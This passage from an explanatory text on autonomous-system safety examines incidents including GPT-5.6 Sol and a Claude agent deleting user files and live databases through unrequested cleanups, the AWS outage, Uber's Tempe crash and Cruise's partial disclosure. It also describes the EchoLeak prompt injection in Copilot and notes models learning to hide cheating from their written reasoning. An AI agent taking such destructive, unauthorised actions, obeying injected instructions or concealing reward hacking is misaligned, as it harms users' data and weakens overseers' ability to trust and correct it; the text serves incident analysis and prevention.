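Suppose the new version saves customers $10,000 a day in total and one new version in ten has such a fault. Holding a release back for those three days costs about $29,700 in lost savings and prevents an average of about nine ruined tasks. The delay is therefore worthwhile if a ruined task costs more than about $3,200. A badly worded letter costs less than that and a deleted customer database probably costs more, so the same company may sensibly release a writing tool at once and a database tool in stages.

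Delay does more harm when the new version fixes a known danger, because customers who wait for it remain exposed. Staged release also does little to reveal problems that arise only when many people use a system, such as the higher margins at neighbouring petrol stations.

### Deleted files and databases

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol on 9 July 2026. Programmers can use it in Codex, an agent that runs commands on their computers. The next day, Sol deleted most of the files in technology investor Matt Shumer's home directory, the folder that holds a user's own documents. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671*, a sub-agent doing a cleanup got the directory's location wrong and ran a command that deletes a folder and everything in it. Shumer stopped the process, but much of the data was already gone.

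Other users reported similar losses. The developer Bruno Lemos asked Sol for a small set of test data. Sol produced it, ran its tests, then began an unrequested cleanup that deleted his live database, as 鹭羽 (2026) reports in *危！GPT-5.6会自动删文件，AI初创老板痛失整台Mac*. eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* reports that Joey Kudish also lost files to an unrequested cleanup after Sol had finished his task correctly.

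OpenAI had warned of this risk in its safety test report, the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). The *System Card* states that Sol sometimes interpreted instructions too permissively, "assuming that actions are allowed unless they're explicitly and unambiguously prohibited". In one case inside the company, a user authorised Sol to delete virtual machines (computers simulated on a remote server) numbered 1, 2 and 3. Sol could not find them, so it chose 5, 6 and 7 without asking, ended the programs running on them and deleted working files. OpenAI found that Sol took seriously unwanted actions more often than GPT-5.5, though still rarely, and advised users to supervise it during long coding tasks. Сизов (2026), in *Нова флагманська модель OpenAI самостійно видаляє файли*, notes that the warning appeared two weeks before the release.

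Another result in the same document was more reassuring. OpenAI tests whether a model can finish a task without overwriting a user's changes to the files. Sol scored slightly below GPT-5.5 at avoiding overwrites, and the two were level when they also had to complete the task. OpenAI had given earlier models extra instructions to be cautious, and it trained Sol to manage without them. The test covers only the user's work in the task's own files, so a good score gives little assurance that an agent won't delete a folder somewhere else.

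A few reports cannot show how often this happened, and the users' settings also mattered. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux said the company had investigated "a handful" of cases. Most commonly, the user had given Codex full access to the computer, without a sandbox, which restricts what a program can touch, and without automatic review of risky commands. Sol then tried to make the name for the home directory refer to a temporary folder, and deleted the real home directory by mistake. According to OpenAI's *Codex — full documentation*, the default sandbox typically restricts the agent to the folder it is working in, so leaving it on should have kept this mistake from reaching the user's other files.

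Sottiaux also said such deletions happen "extremely rarely", as Slashdot's *OpenAI Acknowledges GPT-5.6 May Accidentally Delete Files, Calls It 'Honest Mistake'* reports. That may be true, but it is not very reassuring without a rate. If one task in a million ended this way and users ran ten million tasks a day, ten people would lose their files daily.

### What reversible actions would have changed

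If Codex had moved the files to a holding folder for a week instead of deleting them, Shumer could have moved them back. Sol would have made the same mistake at the same speed, but each action would have taken only a few minutes to undo. Lemos had made a backup by hand an hour earlier, so he could have lost at most an hour of data. Kudish also recovered his files from backups.

Reversibility matters most when an agent acts too fast for anyone to intervene. In April 2026, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small software company, in nine seconds. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that the same command also deleted the backups. Nine seconds is too short for an alarm or an off switch to help. A separate backup that the agent had no permission to delete would have helped.

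Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* describes another loss, this time with an Anthropic model, so switching from OpenAI to a competitor is not a sufficient precaution.

OpenAI later changed Codex so that it checks a target before deleting it and users cannot switch on full access by accident, according to Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026), a second-hand account. The check protects against a wrong target, while a holding folder also protects users when the agent deletes a folder it meant to delete but should have kept.

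Some actions cannot be made reversible. Nobody can recall a password that an agent has sent to a stranger, and Knight could not simply return its shares. A holding folder also takes up disk space, so it doesn't help if the agent's job is to free space. For such actions, the company has to rely on limits and human approval.

### The AWS outage of 20 October 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computing power and storage to other companies. Its *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains how two copies of one program disabled a large part of AWS's Virginia operation, starting at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on 19 October.

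DynamoDB is a database service that many other AWS services depend on. To reach it, a program looks up its name in DNS and gets the numerical addresses of machines that can handle the request. AWS updates these addresses automatically. One program, the Planner, regularly writes a new plan that lists which machines to use. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, put the plans into effect. The copies work independently so that if one fails, the others can carry on.

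That night the Enactors interfered with each other in the following way:

1. The first Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in use, and started to apply it. It then ran into unusually long delays.
2. The Planner meanwhile produced many newer plans, and the second Enactor quickly applied one of them.
3. The first Enactor reached DynamoDB's main address and replaced the new plan with its old one. It did not repeat the check, which was out of date by then.
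4. The second Enactor started its routine cleanup, which deletes plans much older than the one it has just applied. It deleted the first Enactor's plan, which was now in use.

DynamoDB's main address in Virginia was now empty. The deletion also prevented any Enactor from applying another plan, so people had to repair the system by hand. Each program had done something reasonable, and the extra copies that AWS kept for reliability made the conflict possible.

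The engineers found the cause in 50 minutes and had restored the addresses by 2:25 a.m., but the event lasted until 2:20 the following afternoon. More than 80% of the outage came after they had repaired the original fault. A single deletion did the initial damage, and stopping the Enactors would not have undone it, so the loss relation must be adjusted for such cases. The loss depends on the harm per minute and on how many minutes pass before customers can work again.

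Recovery took so long because other systems had fallen behind. The program that manages AWS's physical servers has to check in with each of them every few minutes, and it needs DynamoDB to do so. After more than two and a half hours without it, so many servers needed attention at once that requests expired before the program could handle them. Retrying them added to the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this. After several attempts, engineers limited the incoming work at 4:14 a.m. and restarted some of the machines to clear the queues. By 5:28 the program was working again, but it had left a backlog of network settings that took until 10:36 to clear.

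The outage also affected people who may never have heard of DynamoDB. heise online's *AWS Outage* reports that the messaging service Signal was down for hours.

AWS switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could fix the fault and add protection against wrong plans. It also announced a test of how the server-management program recovers and a limit on incoming work based on the length of the queue. The test and the limit are probably more valuable, because they would also help after an outage with a different cause.

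### When stopping does harm

An automatic safeguard made the AWS outage worse. The safeguard regularly checks the machines that distribute traffic among servers and takes unhealthy ones out of service. That morning AWS was adding new machines before their network settings had arrived, so healthy equipment alternately failed and passed the checks, and the safeguard removed working capacity during the outage. At 9:36 a.m. engineers switched off part of the safeguard, and the connection errors it had caused stopped. AWS has since decided to limit how much capacity the safeguard can remove at once. Any program that can shut things down is itself an autonomous system and needs such a limit.

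False alarms may still be worth their cost. Suppose a broker loses $50,000 in business for every minute it is disconnected, while a fault like Knight's costs $10 million a minute. Disconnecting while it investigates is worthwhile if the chance of a real fault is above 0.5%, so the broker could accept almost 200 false alarms for each real one. People would probably stop reacting long before the two-hundredth alarm, as Knight's staff had with their e-mails. An alarm that is usually false should therefore trigger an automatic pause instead of a message. In the 2010 flash crash, the exchange's automatic pause lasted only five seconds, and prices began to recover soon afterwards.

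Stopping a system is riskier when other people depend on it. If a hospital's drug-ordering system makes a mistake in one order in 10,000, switching it off may endanger more patients than leaving it on, unless the staff can go back to paper at once. The hospital has to prepare the paper forms and practise with them beforehand. Otherwise it has the authority to stop the system but no safe way to do so.

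A company can often reduce a service instead of stopping it. During the AWS outage, engineers slowed less urgent work so that requests from people waiting for an answer would get through. Similarly, when GPT-5.6's cybersecurity safeguards block users by mistake, OpenAI lets them retry their request with a less capable model.

### Keeping capacity in reserve

In 2018 Woods set out a theory of "graceful extensibility", his term for a system's ability to extend its capacity when events push it towards its limits, the opposite of brittleness. A system with this ability keeps some capacity spare, detects when it is running out, and finds more before it is gone, often by borrowing from a neighbouring system. Woods assumes that surprises will keep coming, so he puts more weight on having capacity left to respond than on predicting each one.

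AWS's server-management program shows what happens when capacity runs out. Suppose, with invented figures, that a program can handle 100 requests a minute and each request expires after ten minutes. If 500 requests are queued, the last one waits five minutes and succeeds. If 2,000 are queued, any beyond the first 1,000 expire before their turn and rejoin the queue. The program is then constantly busy and may never catch up, although nothing in it is broken. Operators should restrict new work at 700 or 800 requests, while the program still looks healthy.

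The same applies to people. If a delivery company's remote operators are usually busy for 40 minutes an hour, the company could send out fewer robots and call in trained colleagues from another district when that rises to 50 minutes. It would have to arrange this in advance, because it couldn't train those colleagues during a power cut.

The main objection to spare operators is that they cost money every day but may be needed on only three days a year. A manager who cuts them will see lower costs at once and no other effect for months. The law of stretched systems also suggests that the company will eventually use any slack to run more robots. Woods's theory does not specify how much spare capacity is enough, but a company can get a rough answer from a rehearsal. It can switch off part of the system at a quiet hour, record how long people take to notice, decide and restore the service, and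 measure how close the operators' workload comes to 60 minutes an hour.

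## Investigating what happened

After a real failure, someone has to find out why it happened, but the evidence starts to disappear immediately. Computers overwrite their logs, engineers install a repaired version of the system, and witnesses who have heard the outcome begin to remember events differently.

### Six steps

An investigation can proceed in this order:

1. Preserve the records. Copy the logs, video, settings and software version before anyone restarts or repairs the system, and list what is missing.
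2. Rebuild the sequence of events with times, without explaining it yet.
3. State what the system and each person could know at each moment.
4. Compare the behaviour with the claim, including the operating conditions and the human help it assumed.
5. Trace the design and management decisions that made the behaviour possible.
6. Test the explanation against similar events that ended well.

An investigator who starts with the fifth step will tend to collect records that fit a theory. The sixth step is easy to forget because nobody investigates journeys without accidents.

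### The death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's software was driving the car, a modified Volvo, at about 44 mph. An operator sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over if necessary. The official account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents.

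The operator told investigators that her phone had been in her purse and she had been using the tablet on which operators noted unusual events. The tablet's log showed that she had not touched it for the last 19 minutes. A camera inside the car showed her looking down for 34% of the time it was moving, and a streaming service's records showed her account playing a television programme throughout the trip. Her statement conflicted with three separate sources, so the finding does not depend on anyone's memory.

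Video can also understate how far away a person was visible. In the recording from the front of the car, Herzberg appears only about two seconds before the impact, which suggests that nobody could have seen her in time. Four nights later, the police placed an officer in dark clothes with a bicycle near the same spot, and a colleague driving the same car saw the officer from 637 feet away. That driver was travelling at 5 mph and knew what to look for, so the test overstates the distance at which an ordinary driver would have seen Herzberg. But Uber's car was only about 350 feet away when its sensors first detected her.

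Uber's rules required a drug test after a crash, but nobody asked the operator to take one, so there will never be a result. A police specialist who examined her at the scene found no grounds for a test.

### The last six seconds

The software's log and the camera show what the car and the operator were doing at each moment.

| Seconds before impact | What the software took Herzberg for | Where it expected her to go | The operator |
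|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction | Looking down |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere | Looking down |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere | Looking down |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | Looking down |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Along the next lane or nowhere | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere | Looking down |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | Looking down |
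| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's way | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path | Looks up about 0.2 seconds later |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path | Hears an alarm |
| 0.02 | Bicycle | Into the car's path | Turns the wheel |

The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. Whenever it changed its classification of her, it stopped using her earlier positions and treated her as a new object, even though she was walking steadily across the road. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle would follow its lane and that an unknown object would stay where it was. Uber had also not designed it to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

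The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then suppressed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because false alarms might make the car brake or swerve violently. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to act, but the software did not alert her. By the end of that second, the car could not avoid a crash within Uber's limits on braking. In that case, the software was designed to sound an alarm and slow the car gently, not to brake hard to reduce the force of the impact. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and the operator braked 0.7 seconds later.

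The one-second delay in braking probably mattered less than the software's earlier discarding of Herzberg's tracking history. Uber limited both how hard the car could brake and how quickly the braking could build up. A rough calculation from those limits and the recorded speeds suggests that braking 1.2 seconds before impact would have reduced the impact speed to between 30 and 35 mph. To stop in time, the software had to start braking a little over two seconds before impact, and by then it had been detecting Herzberg for more than three seconds.

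The operator had less information than this table gives. The car was leaving a curve when its sensors first detected Herzberg, and even an attentive driver might not have been looking in her direction. From 3.9 seconds before impact, an attentive driver would have had her in view. The NTSB estimates that such a driver would have had two to four seconds to start responding, enough to prevent the crash.

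### From the car to the company

In 2016 Uber argued publicly that California's rules for self-driving cars did not fit its vehicles, because the vehicles needed a human operator at the controls at all times. Macrae (2022) cites this statement in *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems*, which shows that Uber was offering a car together with an attentive person. On the night of the crash, the system reported no sensor failure and the software did what Uber had designed it to do, but the operator was not paying attention.

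Several management decisions had made the car more dependent on its safety operator. One was to switch off Volvo's emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variants of Herzberg's movements with its system switched on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result, and its simulations assumed perfect sensors, but Thatcham Research, a British test centre, repeated the scene with a dummy and found that a standard car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly.

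In autumn 2017 Uber also reduced the crew from two operators to one, which allowed it to run more cars. Supervisors seldom checked the video of operators, but their checks between April 2017 and February 2018 caught 18 operators breaking the ban on phones. The division had over 1,000 employees but no dedicated safety manager, so the head of operations did that job as well. Its trainers taught operators to watch for people crossing away from crosswalks, a behaviour its engineers had left out of the software.

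The last step is to look at journeys that ended well. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and operators regularly met people crossing where they should not. On the same road 23 minutes earlier, the operator had looked down for 26.5 seconds without harm. Her inattention was therefore dangerous only in combination with something else.

The most useful comparison would be with the logs of earlier encounters. Suppose 400 people in those logs crossed away from a crosswalk, and the software kept changing its classification of 100 of them. If operators braked in 97 of those cases and the other three people got across just in time, the operators' braking had been hiding a serious fault that the company could have found without an accident. If the software had instead tracked all but one of the 400 correctly, the investigator would have to ask what was unusual about Herzberg. These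 figures are invented, but a company that keeps its logs can obtain the real ones.

According to Macrae, police calculated that Herzberg needed to walk only another 2.1 feet to be clear of the car. At an ordinary pace, that takes about half a second. If she had been half a second quicker, there would probably have been no investigation, even though Uber would have had the same software, operator and managers.

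### What an account of the operator leaves out

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision, Herzberg's crossing while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight. Prosecutors charged only the operator, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

Uber already had a strict rule about phones and had dismissed nine people for breaking it, so blaming only the operator would have led to a remedy that was already in place. A new operator would have had the same monotonous job, which people do badly even when motivated, and the software would still have lost track of the next person crossing.

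Macrae reanalysed 48 public documents about the crash and sorted what he found into five sources of risk:

- Structural risks concern how a fault spreads. A wrong classification prevented a correct prediction, which in turn prevented early braking.
- Organisational risks include missing supervision, expertise and regulation.
- Technological risks come from what engineers build a machine to do or ignore, such as the delay before braking.
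- Epistemic risks concern what a company fails to learn. One test car had reportedly driven on the pavement, and the event waited several days for a review.
- Cultural risks come from shared habits and pressures. Uber was reportedly aiming to launch a driverless taxi service by the end of 2018, and staff who thought the cars unsafe had no authority to stop the tests.

The list is most useful for tracing connections between these risks. For instance, the desire to record more miles reportedly contributed to the decision to use one operator per car. A few days before the crash, a manager who thought the fleet was producing more incidents than staff could review recommended that Uber "not drive the cars more than is necessary". An investigator who considered only the operator would have had no reason to look for that warning.

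Much of this comes from press interviews with current and former employees, so it is less certain than the car's log. The sources also differ on why Uber restricted emergency braking. Uber told the NTSB that it suppressed braking because of false alarms. Macrae cites press reports that link the restrictions to a new target of at most one "bad experience" per ride. Both could be true, since braking for a false alarm gives a passenger a bad ride.

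Macrae calls his framework provisional. Because it starts from a failure, it has the same limits as the study of eighteen aviation cases. Its categories also overlap, and the suppressed braking fits at least three of them. They work better as a list of places to look than as a way to measure how much each one contributed.

### Extra records for AI agents

An AI agent may fail because of one sentence in an e-mail it has read, so investigating the failure requires different records from a car's log of positions and speeds. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sets out what an investigator needs in order to look for such causes.

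| Record | What it can reveal | Why outsiders often lack it |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions from the developer and the user | Whether the task was unclear or the instructions conflicted | They may contain personal or confidential information |
| Context, such as web pages, files and e-mails the agent read | Whether false information or a hidden instruction misled it | It may include other people's data, and pages change |
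| Tool use, including permissions, commands and error messages | What the agent did, and what it had the power to do | Part of it may exist only on the user's computer |
| System version, settings and recent changes | Whether an update introduced the fault, and who else is exposed | Developers treat many of the details as trade secrets |
| Reasoning record, the text an agent writes while working out what to do | What the agent appeared to assume or intend | Developers seldom release it |

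Public databases of AI incidents rely on news reports and voluntary submissions, so they usually lack activity logs and details about the systems and tools involved. Developers have more of this information but may not keep it for long. In 2025 Anthropic stored its customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and both Anthropic and OpenAI offered some customers an agreement to store nothing. A customer who discovers damage six weeks after it happened may find that the evidence no longer exists.

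Some of these limits exist for good reasons. A full log of an agent that manages someone's e-mail contains the private messages of everyone who wrote to that person. Companies are also unsure whether a record they share could be used against them in court, and no secure, standardised channel exists for sharing it. Ezell and colleagues suggest putting a redacted log in the incident report and keeping the complete one for investigators who ask for it. This protects privacy, but the public then has to trust the few people who have seen the evidence. Even a company that publishes its own incidents, as OpenAI has begun to do, chooses what to include.

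Security researchers found a flaw, called EchoLeak, in the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot. An e-mail with hidden instructions could make Copilot disclose private data without the user clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw. Ezell and colleagues had only public information, without the missing records, so they could not determine whether Copilot had mistaken the instructions for the user's own or had recognised them as foreign and obeyed anyway. Marking outside text more clearly might help in the first case but would hardly help in the second.

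The agent's written reasoning might distinguish the two, but it is weaker evidence than a log of commands. It does not always match the process that produced the answer, and training that penalises a model for writing about cheating can teach it to cheat without writing about it. An investigator should therefore check the reasoning against what the agent did.

Agents have one advantage over cars, because an investigator can run the same event again. If an agent leaks a document in 40 of 100 reruns with the suspicious e-mail and in none of 100 without it, the e-mail is almost certainly part of the cause. The investigator can then remove a permission or change an instruction and see whether the leaks stop. These tests require the same version, settings and context as on the day, so investigators can't run them if the developer has deleted that version.

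### The part that Cruise left out

Complete records are of little use if a company shows investigators only some of them. On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the impact as a side collision, and the taxi tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at roughly 7 mph. She was seriously injured.

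Cruise met officials the next day. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said that the video it saw ended when the taxi first stopped, and that it learned about the dragging from another agency. Cruise replied that it had shown the whole video. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired, later found that employees at several meetings had meant to rely on the video to show officials what happened. Poor internet connections may have prevented officials from seeing the dragging, and the employees did not mention it.

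A video that ends at the first stop makes the human driver's mistake look like the only problem. Officials might ask whether the taxi could have braked sooner, but they would have no reason to ask whether its software could detect a person underneath it. Every other Cruise taxi with the same software had that weakness in detection, and the taxis kept running for about three more weeks.

On 24 October the department suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars. Cruise then stopped its driverless fleet across the country and recalled the software in 950 cars, and its chief executive resigned. In 2024 the company agreed to pay the federal road safety regulator $1.5 million over incomplete crash reports. It also agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine, admitting that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation. General Motors stopped funding the taxi business that December.

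An investigator can guard against this by asking for the original recording that runs from well before the first contact until someone switches the vehicle off. It also helps to note who supplied each file and when, and where the file begins and ends.

### Judging decisions without the ending

In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people descriptions of historical events and told some of them how the events had ended. Those who knew the ending judged it more likely than the others did, even when he asked them to answer as if they did not know. This effect is called hindsight bias, and every accident investigator is exposed to it.

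In a statement added to the Tempe report, NTSB vice chairman Bruce Landsberg called the crash "predictable and avoidable". An investigator can check such a judgement only against evidence from before the event. Uber had trained its operators to expect people to cross the road away from crosswalks, and it knew that some operators used their phones. Landsberg is therefore right that a crash of this kind was foreseeable. It is less clear that anyone could have predicted how the software would lose track of a woman with a bicycle.

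A company can reduce the bias by giving reviewers a decision without its outcome. For example, it could show engineers from another department a plan to use one operator per car, with occasional video checks, and ask what they expect to go wrong. It should also include some decisions that turned out well. If the engineers object to those as often as to the ones that turned out badly, their objections are weak evidence of what caused the accident.

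### The dispute over root causes

A draft of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, quoted by Ezell and colleagues, asks companies to provide a "root cause analysis" after a serious incident. Richard Cook, the physician who wrote about how complex systems fail, rejects the idea of a root cause because an accident needs several faults at once. The Tempe crash supports his view, since an attentive operator, Volvo's own braking system, or software that remembered Herzberg's earlier positions would each probably have saved her.

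People who have to act on a report still need priorities, and one way to set them is to ask which change would prevent the most future accidents. Dismissing the operator removes one distracted person. A camera that detects distraction and sounds a warning affects all 254 operators who worked in Tempe, and better tracking affects every car, even when its operator is distracted. Ranking remedies this way doesn't imply that the most useful one corrects the "real" cause.

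### Chains of events and missing controls

Many investigators describe an accident as a chain. In Tempe, Uber removed the second operator, the remaining operator watched a programme, the software lost track of Herzberg and then suppressed braking, and the car hit her. Ezell and colleagues use a similar "chain of causes" for AI agents, running from design choices and circumstances to the agent's error. Investigators can check most links against a record, and each link is a possible place to intervene.

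However, investigators have to choose where the chain of events begins. It could start with the phone, with the single operator, or with Uber's decision to test in Arizona, and each choice directs attention to someone different. Omissions, such as Uber's failure to appoint a safety manager, are also hard to place in the chain because they didn't happen at a specific time.

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, treats accidents as failures of control. In her account, every controller, whether a program, a person or an agency, has something it must keep safe. It gives commands, receives feedback, and acts on its own model of the situation. The investigator asks why each controller's actions seemed reasonable at the time, and which information or authority it lacked.

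| Controller | What it had to control | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Driving software | The car's path around people | Herzberg's earlier positions after each new classification |
| Operator | The software | A warning that the software was in difficulty |
| Uber's managers | The operators' attention and the risks of testing | Regular checks of the video and a safety plan |
| State of Arizona | The companies testing on its roads | Safety plans to review before testing began |

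This method can explain accidents in which every part works as designed, such as the AWS outage. It also includes managers and regulators from the start, whereas a chain of events often reaches them last or not at all.

In return, the method needs far more access and time, and it doesn't rank the causes. Two analysts may also identify different controllers for the same accident. In hindsight, almost any accident looks like a failure of control, because an investigator can always think of some feedback that would have helped. Hindsight bias can therefore return, with investigators blaming managers instead of the operator.

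Both kinds of account need testing against uneventful journeys. If removing the second operator mattered because nobody was left to discourage phone use, stored video should show lone operators looking down more often than paired ones. If the two groups looked down equally often, that explanation would be wrong, though a second person might still have noticed Herzberg.

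## Changing the organisation after a surprise

An investigation usually ends with recommendations, which somebody must carry out while the company keeps releasing new versions and running into new problems. Even a good recommendation can fail if nobody is responsible for it or if the system has changed by the time the company acts.

### The strategic agility gap

David Woods's strategic agility gap is the difference between how fast an organisation adapts and how fast new challenges arise, so a company can improve every year and still fall further behind. Suppose a robot company meets six new kinds of problem a month and changes its practice in response to four. After a year it has 24 unsolved problems. It then hires more engineers and deals with five a month, but it also expands into new cities and meets eight, so its backlog grows by three a month instead of two.

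Woods thinks success drives the gap. A system that works well attracts more users, becomes connected to other systems, and gives outsiders something to exploit. For example, hospitals connected their computers because it was useful, and in 2016 and 2017 criminals used those connections to lock hospitals' files and demand payment.

Managers can overlook the gap because staff keep solving small problems before anyone else notices them. Woods describes three reasons managers give for not investing in the staff's ability to do this: surprises are rare, the record is improving, and the people involved should have followed the rules. The record often is improving, but average performance can improve while the rare failures get bigger. Managers who blame rule-breaking tend to tighten the rules. Staff may then stop helping outside their own role, or keep working around the rules without telling anyone.

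### A transport firm in Hurricane Sandy

At Knight Capital, the technicians had to involve senior managers before anyone could stop the trading. Woods contrasts this with a large transport firm that the researcher Deary observed during Hurricane Sandy in 2012. As the storm approached New York, the firm set up temporary teams to report on the weather's effects. It also brought key people from different departments together in local command centres, where they could follow events and change plans. Staff closest to the work could act on their own initiative. The firm gave up some cost controls where safety was at risk, and it tried not to overload busy people with requests.

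The firm made these arrangements before the storm and had plenty of practice, because disruption was a normal part of its business. This is a single case of a firm that coped well, so it cannot show how often the same methods fail. A hurricane also gives days of warning, while Knight lost its money in 45 minutes. The case is better evidence for deciding in advance who may act than for reorganising during an emergency.

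From such cases, and from companies that run large web services, Woods derives four capabilities:

- **Initiative close to the work.** People can respond when the plan no longer fits, without waiting for instructions. Managers still have to coordinate them, or different units will work against each other.
- **Mutual help between units.** One unit gives up some of its own time to help another that is in trouble, and trusts the other to do the same later. Targets that cover only a unit's own results discourage this.
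- **Direct experience of surprise.** People who have seen a surprise develop understand better how their colleagues change priorities under pressure.
- **Study of surprises handled well.** Most companies investigate only events that caused serious loss. Events that ended well can reveal what usually keeps the system working, and there are many more of them.

### A review cycle

A company can practise all four in a short review after each surprise. AHRQ's *Reviewing the Team's Performance*, a guide for hospital teams from the US health research agency, recommends going over the key events and asking what went well and what could improve, without blaming individuals. The leader then summarises the lessons and sets goals. For an autonomous system, the team should also name an owner, revise the claim, change the test and set a date for checking the effect.

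Suppose a company's delivery robot waits on the driveway of a fire station because the lowered kerb looks like a place to cross. A remote operator happens to be watching and moves it twenty seconds before a fire engine comes out. Nobody is hurt and the parcel arrives on time.

| Result of the review | Example |
|---|---|
| Owner | The head of routing, who can change the map and delay a release |
| Revised claim | The robot works on mapped pavements, but does not wait on driveways used by emergency vehicles |
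| Changed test | Every new version must pass ten simulated driveways with lowered kerbs |
| Date for checking | In six weeks, the owner compares the number of stops on such driveways before and after the change |

The operator acted on her own initiative, and the mapping team may have to put off its own work to help. If the engineers watch the recording with her, they also experience some of the surprise. The company can learn all this from an event that did no harm.

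The owner should count stops rather than collisions with fire engines, because there will probably be no collisions before or after the change. Suppose the logs show 12 stops in the six weeks before the change and 2 in the six weeks after, with the same number of trips past driveways in each period. If the change had made no difference, each of the 14 stops would have been equally likely to fall in either period, and the chance of two or fewer falling in the second would be about 0.6%. The change therefore probably worked.

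A before-and-after comparison is misleading if the company starts a review only after an unusually bad period. If robots get stuck four times in an average month and the company holds a review after a month with nine, the next month will probably have about four again, whatever the company decides in the review. To avoid this, the company can use a longer baseline or make the change in half of the districts first.

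### Learning from failed launches

*Failing to Learn* (2010), by the management researchers Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai, used rocket launches to study whether organisations learn from failure, separating the effects of earlier failures from those of earlier successes. According to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*, the study covered more than 4,600 launches in nine countries from 1957 to 2004, of which 426 failed. Organisations that had experienced failures were less likely to fail later. After a year, they also kept 89% of the knowledge from a failure, but only 34% of the knowledge from a success.

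The researchers inferred "knowledge" here from later results and did not test what the engineers remembered. They found little learning from success, though University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010) reports that they did not rule it out in other settings.

There is a serious problem with the usual statistical method in this field. It predicts each result from the number of earlier successes and the number of earlier failures. Bennett and Snyder (2017), in *The Empirics of Learning from Failure*, showed that this method can find "learning" in random data. Suppose eleven launches go as follows, with S for success and F for failure:

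S S S **F** S S S S **F** S S

Two of these launches came after exactly three successes. The first had no earlier failures and failed, while the second had one and succeeded. Two launches also came after exactly seven successes, and again the one with more earlier failures succeeded. This pattern appears in any series unless two failures occur in a row, because each failure raises the count of earlier failures just before the next success, so it doesn't show that failure teaches people to succeed.

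Bennett and Snyder generated 1,000 random data sets in which, by design, nobody learned anything, yet the method nearly always showed an effect. They list the launch study among the studies that use this method, but they did not reanalyse its data. They also note that other variables in such studies may reduce the problem.

Bennett and Snyder then applied a different method to 111,719 American liver transplants to test whether a death at a hospital changed the result of the next operation there. After a death, the next patient's risk of dying within a day was about 0.7 percentage points higher than the usual 1.2%, with a wide margin of error, whereas quick learning should have lowered it. A staff shortage lasting several days could produce this pattern. The method would also miss lessons that take months to put into practice, so they conclude only that they found no direct evidence of learning.

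The launch study is therefore weak evidence for the size of the effect. It also concerns failures that nobody can overlook, but an AI agent may delete a file by mistake and report success, and a company cannot learn from a failure it does not know about. On the other hand, a software company that has corrected a fault can copy the correction to every machine within hours, which a rocket maker cannot do.

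### What debriefs improve

The evidence for debriefs is stronger. In a debrief, people discuss a specific recent event to work out how to do better. *Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?* (Tannenbaum and Cerasoli, 2013) combined 46 samples with 2,136 people or teams. On average, results were 0.67 standard deviations better with a debrief than without one. A standard deviation measures how much results usually vary. The average debrief took only 18 minutes.

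Tannenbaum and Cerasoli describe this as an improvement of about 25%. That figure matches a change in rank, from doing better than 50% of the comparison group to doing better than about 75% of it after a debrief. The gain in the work itself may be much smaller. If a team's inspections take 60 minutes on average with a standard deviation of 6 minutes, an improvement of 0.67 standard deviations saves 4 minutes, or about 7%. A manager who budgets for 25% less time would overestimate the saving, even if the debriefs worked as well as in the studies.

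The average falls to 0.54 standard deviations without three unusually large results. Only six of the 46 samples came from real work, and their average was 0.56. Many of the studies did not assign people to debriefs at random, so the better teams may have been more likely to hold them. Australian Catholic University gives this evidence a modest quality rating, and gives a later analysis of 61 studies a lower one.

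Debriefs probably help remote operators, whose work resembles that of the medical and military teams in such studies. But debriefs do not change the machine, which will repeat its mistake unless somebody changes its software, permissions or surroundings. Debriefs also work only under certain conditions. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli included only those in which people took an active part, discussed specific events, used more than one source of information and did not fear punishment, which would exclude a meeting where a manager reads out an incident report.

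### Near misses that look like successes

A company can hold a debrief only if somebody recognises there is something to discuss. In 2002 the space shuttle Atlantis lost a piece of foam insulation at launch but completed its mission, and NASA investigated very little. The next year foam broke off Columbia and the shuttle was destroyed, killing its seven crew members. Investigators then went through 30,000 documents and recommended 29 changes.

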